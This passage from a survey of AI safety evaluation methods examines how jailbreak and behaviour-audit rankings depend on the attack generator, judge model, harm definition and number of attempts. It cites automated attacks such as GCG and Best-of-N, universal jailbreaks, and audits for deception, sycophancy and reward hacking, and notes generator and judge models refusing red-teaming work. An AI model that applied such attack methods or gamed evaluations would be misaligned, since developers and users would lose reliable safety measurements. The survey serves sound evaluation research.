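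No study of current frontier models has run several unrelated generators against all of them while keeping the method, goals, judge and budget fixed. The targets in the survey date from 2023 to 2025, and the newest in *Jailbreak Foundry* is GPT-5.1. We can estimate roughly how often a single attack method would put two models 10 points apart in the wrong order, at least for the models in the survey, but nobody can yet give the equivalent figure for a single generator. When two of the latest models are only a few points apart under one generator, their order may well depend on who or what wrote the attacks.

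## When the generator or judge is related to a ranked model

Testers sometimes rank a model that also helps run the test. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked six models from four companies with 200 harmful goals. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the attacks and was also one of the six targets. In other tests, the generator or judge is a different model from the same family (the same developer's line of models) as a ranked model.

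A generator or judge related to a ranked model could bias the ranking in three ways. The generator may write prompts that suit its own model family, or its safety training may make it refuse to write attacks or write weak ones. The judge may favour text like its own.

### Prompts that suit the generator's own family

Models from one family usually share training data and methods, so a generator might produce the wordings that work on related models. The fit F(g, t) would then be higher for related pairs, and the ranking would make the generator's relatives look less safe than they are. But a generator with the same gaps in its training as a target might never produce the prompts that would make the target fail, and the target would then look safer than it is.

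In the MUSE tests, GPT-4o generated the attacks and was also one of the six models ranked. It came fourth, fifth and fourth safest under the three attack methods. These ranks don't show whether being the generator hurt its position, because GPT-4o might do equally badly against any generator. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the generator on 50 of the goals, with the same targets and judge. The average success rate rose from 25% to 69% under one method, from 69% to 83% under another and from 25% to 40% under the third.

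That is a large change in the overall level of the rates. If GPT-4o's prompts worked especially well against GPT-4o itself, its rate should have risen less than the other targets' rates when DeepSeek replaced it as the generator. The effect of the switch varied between targets, but only one of the six is related to either generator. With 50 goals, the margin of error on a single target's rate is also up to 14 percentage points, so an effect of being related to the generator would have to be large to be detectable.

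Xu and colleagues report only averages that combine related and unrelated pairs of models, so their transfer experiments can't show whether a generator has an advantage against relatives it hasn't trained against. That advantage is still a supposition.

### Generators that refuse to attack

Some generators refuse to write attacks. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained models to play both attacker and defender. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused about 25% of the time when it was supposed to attack, while Qwen models did not show this behaviour.

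Whether a generator refuses also depends on the set-up. Wang and colleagues recorded no refusals by their generators in 6,900 multi-turn attacks, although GPT-4o and GPT-4 come from the same company. Testers can also mistake a technical fault for a refusal. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) attributed 91 refusals to Claude Sonnet, but an audit found that all 91 were capacity failures in Anthropic's service.

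A generator's refusals can lower its own family's safety ranking. Suppose a test has 50 goals about chemistry and 50 about fraud, and the generator's developer has trained all its models thoroughly to refuse harmful chemistry requests. Under a full attack, the generator's relative would answer no chemistry goals and 20 fraud goals, while a rival would answer 20 chemistry goals and 10 fraud goals. The attack success rates would be 20% for the relative and 30% for the rival. If the generator refuses to write about chemistry and the testers count those goals as failed attacks, the rates become 20% and 10%. The relative now looks less safe than the rival because the generator skipped the goals on which the relative would have done best. Dropping those goals from the count gives 40% and 20%, so the order stays wrong. This effect on the ranking is an inference, unlike the refusal rates above, which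 were measured.

### Judges that favour text like their own

Researchers have studied self-preference mostly in ratings of quality, where a judge decides which of two answers is better. Self-preference is easy to mismeasure, since a judge from a strong model family will often prefer that family's answers because they are better.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two explanations by having four families of open-weight models judge every pairing of the four families' answers. No judge scored its own answers. The average support that judge family j gives to candidate family c can be written as

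P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c),

where b(c) is the candidate's general strength and γ(j, c) is the extra support from that particular judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives (4/3) × (b + γ), which mixes favouritism with quality. Comparing the four judges' support for the same candidate gives (4/3) × γ, which removes quality. By the first calculation, Qwen favours its own family by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all. By the second, both do so by 7.6 points.

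The average lift across the four families was 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Much of it may come from familiarity. Judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token in their relatives' answers as to each token in other families' answers, and controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues treat this reduction as descriptive, not as proof that familiarity causes the lift.

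In the newest measurement, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), model judges ranked answers to medical questions higher when the answers came from their own exact model than other judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced one measure of this bias. The study did not compare the judges with physicians, so some of the preference may be deserved.

Not every judge favours its own text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to score models from their own families higher. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family effect for three models after using human ratings to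 remove differences in quality.

### Whether self-preference affects harm judgments

In a safety test, a judge model's preference for familiar text could bias its verdicts in either direction. It might rate a related model's answer as more acceptable and record fewer successful attacks, or rate the answer as more useful, including to an attacker, and record more. The results on quality therefore don't predict the direction of a bias in harm judgments.

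Wang and colleagues compared two possible judges for MUSE, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, on 190 turns from their attacks. The judges chose the same one of five labels for 83.7% of the turns. GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of the turns as full successes, and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7%. They disagreed about full success on 14 turns, and GPT-4o recorded the success each time. If each judge were equally likely to be the stricter one, all 14 disagreements would go the same way about once in 8,000 tries.

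Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 as the judge because it was stricter and was neither the generator nor a target. This was sensible because GPT-4o would otherwise have graded its own attacks, and its more generous count of successful attacks would have made it look like a better attacker. But the comparison isn't evidence that GPT-4o favours its own answers. The 190 turns came from all six targets, and a judge that is equally generous to all of them raises the overall count without changing how the targets compare.

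GPT-5.2 is also an OpenAI model, so Wang and colleagues checked it against WildGuard, an open-weight classifier built on a Mistral model. The two agreed on 98.3% of answers to plain harmful requests, but the targets refused nearly all of those requests, so a classifier that called every answer safe would have agreed roughly 97% of the time. On answers to multi-turn attacks, they agreed only 62.1% of the time when just full compliance counted as success. Agreement rose to 77.9% when partial compliance also counted, partly because WildGuard treats many partial answers as harmful. The check gives some reassurance about GPT-5.2, but it is weakest on the multi-turn attacks, which decide the ranking.

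*MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests AI counsellors for harmful replies, checked directly for self-preference by having Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rejudge replies that GPT-4o mini had already judged. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of replies from GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of replies from Gemini 2.5, and the study takes the similar figures as a sign that neither family received special treatment. Agreement rates cannot establish this, because if each judge were lenient towards the model from its own family, agreement would fall by a similar amount for both models. The test would need to show which judge was more lenient towards which model.

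There is good evidence that some judges favor models from their own family when rating quality. Neither of these checks found such a bias in harm judgments, but both could easily have missed a bias of a few points, which is enough to reorder models with close scores.

### How Petri and Bloom run their audits

In an automated behaviour audit, several stages can involve a model related to one being ranked. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 as a tool for exploring how models behave in invented situations. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to test whether the model deceives its user. An auditor, a generator with a wider role, plans a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what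 they want to hear).

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. It used Claude Opus 4.1 to write the scenarios, run the conversations and score the results for 16 models, some of them Claude models. For each behaviour, it ran three sets of 100 conversations per model and reported the share of conversations that scored at least 7 out of 10.

The conversations diverge quickly. Suppose two targets each manage an airline's booking system and have secret instructions to raise certain fares. One first asks for a list of flights, so the auditor invents one. The other changes a fare straight away, so the auditor invents a confirmation. By the second turn the two models are in different situations, and every later message builds on that difference. Bloom can also begin with different scenarios when a researcher reruns the same configuration. Gupta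 and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that scores varied most in scenarios with middling averages, because small differences in the conversation could raise or lower them. For exact comparisons, Bloom offers a static mode with one fixed message per test.

The choice of auditor can greatly change the scores. Gupta and colleagues had four auditors use the same scenarios to tell an ordinary model from one with a planted quirk. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall. On one quirk, the two models' scores differed by about one point when GPT-5 was the auditor and by about six with the others. The targets were all Claude models, so Opus may have benefited from being related to them, or it may be better at this kind of conversation.

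### Whether the rankings survive a new auditor

Gupta and colleagues tested the stability of one ranking of four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when choosing between options. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if every setting gives the same order and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation and 0.38 when they varied the evaluator's reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as least biased in nearly every setting, but the order of the other three changed. These tests varied the settings of a Claude evaluator but did not try an evaluator from another model family.

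Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, varied the target, auditor and judge in their tool, SimpleAudit. The target explained more of the variation in scores than the auditor or the judge did. They concluded that differences between judges mostly cancel when targets are compared, because a strict judge scores every target strictly, but that differences between auditors do not. Petri passed the same series of checks. However, all the auditors, judges and targets in the main experiment were Qwen3.5 models, so that experiment could not detect an effect of sharing a model family.

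Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, come closest to a direct test. They used Petri with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors, and with Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets, so Grok sometimes audited itself. Three judges from other families scored the results from 1 to 10, with 20 conversations for each average. In some runs the auditor could also browse a real codebase for inspiration. The sycophancy scores were:

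| Auditor | Codebase | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 | Looks less sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 5.70 | 3.35 | Grok |
| Grok 4.5 | No | 7.40 | 2.35 | Grok |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 4.10 | 5.00 | DeepSeek |
| Grok 4.5 | Yes | 6.50 | 2.80 | Grok |

With the codebase, changing the auditor from GPT-5.6 Sol to Grok reversed the order of Grok and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's 0.9-point lead under GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance, but the overall shift is larger than chance would explain. The change of auditor improved Grok's position relative to DeepSeek by 2.7 points without the codebase and by 4.6 points with it.

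This could mean that the Grok auditor attacks its own model less forcefully, or that it misses weaknesses it shares with that model. But the pattern did not extend to reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a task it cannot complete. Without the codebase, the two targets scored almost the same under GPT-5.6 Sol (1.70 for Grok and 1.68 for DeepSeek). Under the Grok auditor, also without the codebase, Grok scored worse than DeepSeek (4.78 against 3.85). The Grok auditor may also be good at applying the kind of pressure that makes DeepSeek sycophantic. Testing both targets with a DeepSeek auditor would help separate these explanations, because a family effect should then favour DeepSeek.

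### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to use an unrelated generator and judge, but capable ones that will do the work are hard to find once the ranking includes all the leading companies' models. An unrelated generator may be much weaker than the targets, which lowers success rates, as Panfilov found. Generators and judges may also refuse or be blocked. OpenAI's service blocked GPT-5.6 Sol when Slater and colleagues used it to test compliance with harmful instructions, though not when it had the codebase. They had also planned to use Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused so often that they replaced it with the three open-weight models.

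Testers can train a generator not to refuse. For *ADVERSA*, this took about ten hours on one graphics processor, starting from Llama 3.1 70B, so the resulting generator is still related to the Llama models. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* turned the safety-trained Qwen3-8B into an effective attacker, but in some runs Qwen3-8B was also the target and the judge during training. Such training removes the refusals but may add another problem that comes from using related models.

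A second option is to use auditors and judges from several model families and average the scores. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 scenarios on each target with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then judged every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. The two targets that did best, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, come from the same families as the auditors. They may well have deserved their results, but an average over all auditors and judges cannot rule out that sharing a family with some of them helped.

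Averaging judges' scores removes favouritism only if every ranked family has an equal share of the panel. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle risks to children, with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. The tested models include GPT-5.4 itself, as well as Kimi K2 and Grok 4.1, whose families have no judge on the panel. If judges were lenient towards their own families, this panel would favour GPT-5.4 over the other two. In Awuni and colleagues' quality ratings, changing the make-up of a balanced panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes.

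Testers can also leave out every score in which the auditor or judge is related to the target. Awuni and colleagues did this in their balanced design, which meant dropping half the data, and the families' estimated strengths stayed the same to four decimal places. It is much harder when the design is unbalanced. Petri 2.0 has six combinations of auditor and judge, and the number left for each family would be:

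| Target's family | Combinations with no relative |
|---|---|
| Claude | 2 of 6 |
| GPT | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini | 4 of 6 |
| Grok | 6 of 6 |

Both combinations left for Claude use the GPT auditor, and both left for GPT use the Claude auditor. If one auditor is more skilled, the models it tests will look worse. This difference canceled out when the models faced the same auditors, but now it would distort the ranking. A third auditor from another family could test both Claude and GPT. This would add 181 conversations per target, and Gemini 3 Pro is the only current judge of the three that could score them and is unrelated to both families.

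## Whether the judge errs equally for every model

A judge can score some models less accurately than others even if it is unrelated to all of them and doesn't prefer text like its own. Models' answers differ in length, tone and layout, and a judge that scores one style accurately may misjudge another. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive way of responding safely. Two judges, one rule-based and one built on GPT-4, often marked these safe responses as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

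### How judge errors enter the score

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it correctly records as successful attacks. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly records as successes. Suppose the attacker makes one attempt per goal and truly succeeds on a share α of them. Harmful responses then add TPR × α to the score, and harmless ones add FPR × (1 − α), so

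expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that are equally easy to break, each giving harmful responses half the time (α = 0.5). The judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, yet the expected ASR is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. These figures determine the judge's error rates. At α = 0.5, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so 80% accuracy means that TPR − FPR = 0.60. The ASR is the average of TPR and FPR, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 for the first model and 1.20 for the second.

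| Target | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 46% |
| B | 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 60% |

A judge can be equally accurate for two models and still compare them unfairly, because accuracy counts both kinds of error together, while missed harmful responses lower the ASR and false alarms raise it. Here the judge misses more of A's harmful responses and raises more false alarms about B. If A's true ASR were 60%, its measured ASR would be 52%, and A would still look safer than B. A would stop looking safer only if its true ASR rose above 73%.

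If the judge had the same error rates for both models, the expected difference between their scores would be (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B). With a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, a true gap of 10 points would shrink to 6, but the order would stay the same. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, tested the effect of random errors by flipping the judge's verdicts at random in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreements. The new rankings closely matched the original, with average Spearman correlations between 0.933 and 0.975. These simulations don't cover a judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on another.

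False positives matter most for the safest models. When α is close to zero, the expected ASR is close to the FPR, so a ranking of models that almost never give in may just show which ones trigger more false positives. The two OpenAI models that scored 2.9% and 3.3% on Gray Swan's biological test would swap places if the judge's FPR were half a percentage point higher for the first than for the second and nothing else differed. Missed successes matter more for models that give in often.

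### Two judges that disagree about the weaker model

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight judges assess the same responses. The responses came from attacking Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct with 520 harmful requests, using GCG and a method that alters a model's internals to suppress refusals. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses to GCG by hand and found 22 successes against Llama 2 (4.2%) and 26 against Llama 3 (5.0%). A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and six of the eight judges also put the two models' success rates within one percentage point of each other.

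The other two judges disagreed about which model was weaker. The counts in the study give their error rates for each model:

| Judge | Target | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 2 | 17 of 22 | 6 of 498 | 4.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 3 | 10 of 26 | 0 of 494 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama 2 | 7 of 22 | 11 of 498 | 3.5% |
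| OpenAI Moderation | Llama 3 | 6 of 26 | 34 of 494 | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer by missing 16 of its harmful responses, 14 of which supplied misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, a content filter, made Llama 3 look less safe by flagging 34 harmless responses. At least 32 of these appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The filter receives only the response, not the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

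This is the most direct evidence that the choice of judge can change the order of two models, but it has limits. Both models are old, released by Meta in 2023 and 2024. One person assigned the labels, and a second annotator might have changed several of the 48 successes. The gap under OpenAI Moderation remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the gap under the HarmBench classifier doesn't. The models were also nearly tied, so neither judge's scores obscured a real difference. When the true gap was large, all eight judges gave the same order, scoring the second attack method 58 to 91 points more successful than GCG.

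### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Testers who know the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true success rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when the judge is a language model, with the judge's error rates estimated from human-labelled responses. In the example above, (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 both give the correct answer of 0.5.

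The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because it divides by their difference, and a small divisor magnifies any error in the measured rates. If they are equal, the judge flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about α. The formula then divides by zero, a case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes from its proof. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows in proportion to 1/(TPR − FPR)². Halving TPR − FPR therefore doubles the typical error.

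Some judges are weak enough for this to matter. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses, about 45% of which were harmful. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, and the others were small general-purpose models with a short set of instructions. The published precision, recall and counts imply these rates:

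| Judge | TPR | FPR | ASR on the same responses | Effect of a one-point error in the ASR on the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 1.2 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 1.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% | 6 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% | 19 points |

Gao didn't tune the instructions or test any leading closed model, so other judges may do much better. But the table shows that the correction is hardly usable with the weakest judge, Qwen2.5-3B, where an ASR of 4% instead of 3% would raise the corrected rate by 19 points.

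Gao also suggests a simpler correction: multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its recorded successes that are real. This works well for HarmBench's classifier on these responses, since 53% × 0.835 is 44%. But Gao points out that it can't restore harmful responses the judge missed. Precision also depends on how many of the responses are harmful. If only 5% were, the same classifier would report an ASR of about 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would still leave 17%, while the full correction would give 5%. Multiplying every model's ASR by 0.835 would therefore exaggerate the danger of the safest models in a ranking.

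### Why each model needs its own error rates

Human labels are expensive, so testers may want to measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every model. In the example, averaging the judge's rates for A and B gives a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. Correcting both scores with these averages gives 38% for A and 62% for B. The two models are equally safe, so the gap between their scores is false, and the correction has widened it from 14 points to 23.

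Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, worked out this bias exactly. If TPR₀ and FPR₀ are the shared rates and TPR and FPR are the judge's real rates for one target, then

bias = [α × (TPR − TPR₀) + (1 − α) × (FPR − FPR₀)] / (TPR₀ − FPR₀).

Suppose attacks truly succeed more often against A than against B. The corrected scores rank the two models in the wrong order exactly when B's bias exceeds A's by more than the true difference in success rates.

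A judge can have different error rates for two models even when it isn't told which model produced the output. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest records of an agent's actions, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps would get less credit for its successes, although the analysis doesn't establish that length itself causes the misses.

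In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the shared correction never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, and its largest bias was 24.5 points. When people instead checked a random sample of each agent's results, the largest bias fell below 0.3 points. The agents were scored on ordinary tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks.

Fiedler found this problem in real data, where two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology exam questions. One judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. For the other judge, the differences were 0.18 and 0.53. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate that favoured the less accurate model. In simulations where the judge's quality differed greatly between models, using a shared correction was worse than using none.

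Safety judges are sensitive to style too. Gao added a refusal sentence before harmful answers that the judges had correctly flagged, without changing the answers. The three general-purpose judges then reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, but HarmBench's classifier reversed only 0.4%. With a general-purpose judge, a model that apologises before complying could therefore rank as safer than one that complies at once.

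### Judges do worst on the responses that decide the score

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested whether judges remain accurate when the target model and the attack method change. They ran five methods against four open-weight models on 100 HarmBench goals, and used a version of the StrongREJECT judge to find apparent successes. People then labelled 6,642 of these and considered only 1,437 harmful. (One passage in the paper gives the number labelled as 6,442, but the two batches, of 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642.)

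The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, split equally between harmful and harmless for every combination of model and method. Guessing would be right half the time, and on average the four judges did only slightly better. Their accuracy also varied by combination. When the models received the harmful requests without rewording, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Averaged over all methods, the smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge.

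Gao found that the same classifier was 90% accurate. The two results are compatible, because Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that another judge had flagged. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Gao's responses came from a set that HarmBench's developers had made to validate the classifier. The accuracy figures in *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore describe difficult cases, and testers can't use them in the equation as error rates for all of a model's responses.

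Difficult cases still have a large effect on the ASR. Suppose a model gives 950 plain refusals and 50 responses that are hard to classify. A judge that gets every refusal right and guesses on the other 50 is 97.5% accurate, yet all its recorded successes come from guesses. Similarly, in the study by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and accepted 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which contained 39 of the 48 real successes.

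Some attack methods benefit more than others from a judge's false positives. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 random variations of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any response. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, 100 harmless responses would produce at least one false success 63% of the time. In one comparison of attacks on the same model, Schwinn and colleagues found that Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

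Adding judges did not solve the problem, because on some goals they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Ameur and colleagues point out that asking one judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict makes it more reliable on responses it usually gets right and less reliable on those it usually gets wrong. Schwinn and colleagues raised average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 goals that were easiest to judge. A ranking based on those goals would be more accurate but less informative about the kinds of harm that are hard to recognise.

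*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compares Grok 4.1 with the judges in Garak, a popular tool that runs ready-made attacks against a model. Most of Garak's judges look for fixed words or patterns. Grok and Garak's judges assessed the same set of about 23,000 responses, from three models in 25 categories of attack. Their verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories and on more than half in six.

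To find out which judge was better, Erez and colleagues compared both with GPT-5.2, whose verdicts matched a person's on 93% of 200 sampled responses. Across the 22 unstable categories, GPT-5.2 agreed with Grok 89% of the time and with Garak's own judges 72% of the time, although Garak's judges did better in four categories. Depending on the judge, a reported ASR could be off by as much as 33 points in either direction.

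Erez and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty depends mainly on the type of attack, not on the target. If so, changing the judge would usually affect all models alike. However, they calculate each attack's margin of error from the judge's overall agreement with the referee and use the same margin for all three models, so the margins would match even if the judge were much less accurate on one model. An overall agreement rate also combines missed successes with false alarms, and these can differ between targets even when accuracy is the same, as with models A and B.

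### Whether FAR.AI's judge could have changed its ranking

In FAR.AI's ranking, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues published enough detail about their judge to test that order. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, rates how far each response complies with the request, how relevant it is and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. A response counts as a success only if it passes all three tests.

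Five members of the FAR.AI team labelled 600 responses to check these verdicts. The judge agreed with the final labels on 89.0% of them. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The errors by model were:

| Target | Failed attacks flagged | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | No successes in the sample |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | No successes in the sample |
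| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

Only Gemini appears in both this check and the main ranking. The other three models in the check are earlier versions of the ranked models, and the judge may not be equally accurate on the newer ones.

The judge disagreed with the first set of labels on 84 responses. The team relabelled these without seeing either verdict and sided with the judge on 18, which raised the agreement from 86% to 89%. The 18 included five GPT-5.5 responses that the first labeller had counted as successes and the judge had not. Because the team relabelled only the disagreements, this review could not have lowered the agreement rate.

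The judge's error rates for Gemini and Grok differ only slightly. If the rates in the table applied to all responses, an attack that truly worked on 90% of goals would score about 68% on Gemini and 70% on Grok. That small gap is unlikely to explain why the expert-chosen attacks included 231 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and 385 for Grok. But with samples of this size, the judge's miss rate might be up to 13 percentage points higher for Gemini than for Grok, which could push many attacks on Gemini below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

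Correcting the judge's errors would reverse the order of Gemini and Grok only if the judge had missed at least 155 more universal jailbreaks for Gemini than for Grok. But in the sample of responses that the judge recorded as failures, more of Grok's were really successes (37 of 102) than Gemini's (21 of 104). So judge error probably didn't put Gemini ahead of Grok, although a check on Grok 4.5 itself would be better evidence.

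The overall miss rate also depends on the sample. For these two models, Timm and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had recorded as successes and as failures. In a test where the judge records far fewer successes, it would probably miss more than a quarter of the real successes.

Timm and colleagues say the error rates across models indicate that the judge's mistakes don't affect comparisons between models. This is reasonable for Gemini and Grok, but nobody knows what share of successes the judge would miss for Claude or GPT, because the sample contained no successes against either. The judge probably didn't miss weaknesses on the scale of Gemini's, since people found no successes in 100 random responses from each of the two earlier models. But it could have missed a few universal jailbreaks. If it missed 40% of the successes against Claude, an attack that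 worked on 90% of goals would score about 54%. That attack could pass the first two stages of FAR.AI's test and would almost certainly fail the third.

The judge's errors also varied by subject, as it missed 33% of successes in biology and 11% in cyber. At a 33% miss rate, even an attack that worked on every biology goal would score 67% on average and reach the 75% threshold only about 8% of the time. The real miss rate must be lower for some attacks, since the test found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. Still, the judge's misses may partly explain why the random search found none in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini.

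### Judge error and disagreement about harm

A judge's measured error rates depend on which responses the human labellers count as harmful, and each team defined harm differently. Schwinn and colleagues counted partial compliance with caveats as harmful and did not require the instructions to work. Timm and colleagues required specific, usable guidance and rejected vague or hedged responses. Wan and colleagues varied the rule by topic. For weapons and hacking, they counted any response that supplied the steps, even if the steps would fail, but they counted fake news only if it could cause harm. A hedged, partial answer about explosives could therefore count as harmful under Schwinn and colleagues' rule but not under Timm and colleagues' rule. A judge that followed one of these two rules perfectly would appear to make mistakes when tested against the other team's labels.

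The two judges that disagreed about Llama 3 in the study by Wan and colleagues seem to have done so for different reasons. OpenAI Moderation was plainly wrong to flag refusals that mentioned bombs, because a refusal isn't harmful under any sensible definition. The HarmBench classifier's misses are harder to call errors, because it counts only unambiguous examples of the requested behaviour. It rejected, for example, an absurd fake news story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Its low score for Llama 3 may partly reflect a stricter definition of misinformation.

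The same question arises when a judge gives a score and testers must choose a cutoff. One judge in that study rated responses from 1 to 5. The ASR was 4.6% when a rating of 3 or more counted as a success, and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and five had developed their own. Another 18 let the judge model decide what counted as harmful. Without a written definition, readers can't tell whether two judges disagree because one made a mistake or because they used different definitions.

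Two definitions of a successful attack can also rank models differently even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose model A gives a partial answer to 20% of harmful requests and a full answer to 2%, while model B gives a partial answer to 3% and a full answer to 8%. If any harmful help counts, the rates are 22% for A and 11% for B, so B is safer. If only full answers count, the rates are 2% for A and 8% for B, so A is safer. More human labels would make these rates more precise, but the choice of definition depends on whether partial answers would help the attackers the customer is worried about.

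## Whether the number of attempts changes the order

Besides defining harm, testers have to choose how many attempts the attacker gets at each goal. The one-shot rate is the share of single attempts that succeed, while best-of-K counts a goal as achieved if at least one of K attempts succeeds. The two rules can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### The same models after one attempt and after fifty

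If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt. After 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, although no single attempt has become more effective.

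Suppose each attack attempt succeeds against model A with probability 0.05 on every goal, and against model B with probability 0.5 on a fifth of the goals and 0 on the rest.

| Attempts per goal | ASR of A | ASR of B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | A |
| 4 | 18.5% | 18.8% | A, narrowly |
| 5 | 23% | 19% | B |
| 10 | 40% | 20% | B |
| 50 | 92% | 20% | B |

The one-shot rate estimates how many harmful answers a model would give if many people each tried once. The best-of-50 rate estimates how many goals one person would achieve with fifty attempts at each. A is the better choice if the provider reliably suspends accounts after three suspicious requests, but B is better against an attacker with many accounts.

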